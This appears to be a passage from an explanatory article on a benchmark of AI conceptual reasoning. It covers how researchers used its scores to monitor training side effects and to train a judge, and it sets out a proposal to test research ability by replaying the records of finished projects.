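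A benchmark stays more informative when researchers use it to check for side effects of training. Dhoot and colleagues did this while training models to avoid risk. They used only critiques written by people, so a judge couldn't score well just by marking down critiques written by models. Most of Qwen3.8-27B's responses ran out of tokens before finishing, which could have looked like poor judgement, so they repeated that test on 324 critiques with a token limit four times as high.

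### From scores to decisions

The documented uses so far are modest. Dhoot and colleagues monitored a model during other training, and the judge experiment used the ratings to train a better judge. Anthropic collaborated on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which shows a leading developer's interest in measuring this ability. The announcement includes no test of whether the scores lead to different decisions or safer systems.

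Bowkis and colleagues propose a way to measure research ability that could help test this link. Researchers would take the notes, code and meeting records from a finished project, give an agent everything up to a certain point, and compare its next steps with those the original team took. The project would have to be more recent than the model's training data, so that the data couldn't include the outcome. If, among models with equal coding skill, those with better LMCA scores made better research decisions, developers would have a stronger reason to train for conceptual reasoning. Researchers could also use the records to check whether an agent drops bad ideas or good ones when it reviews its own plan.
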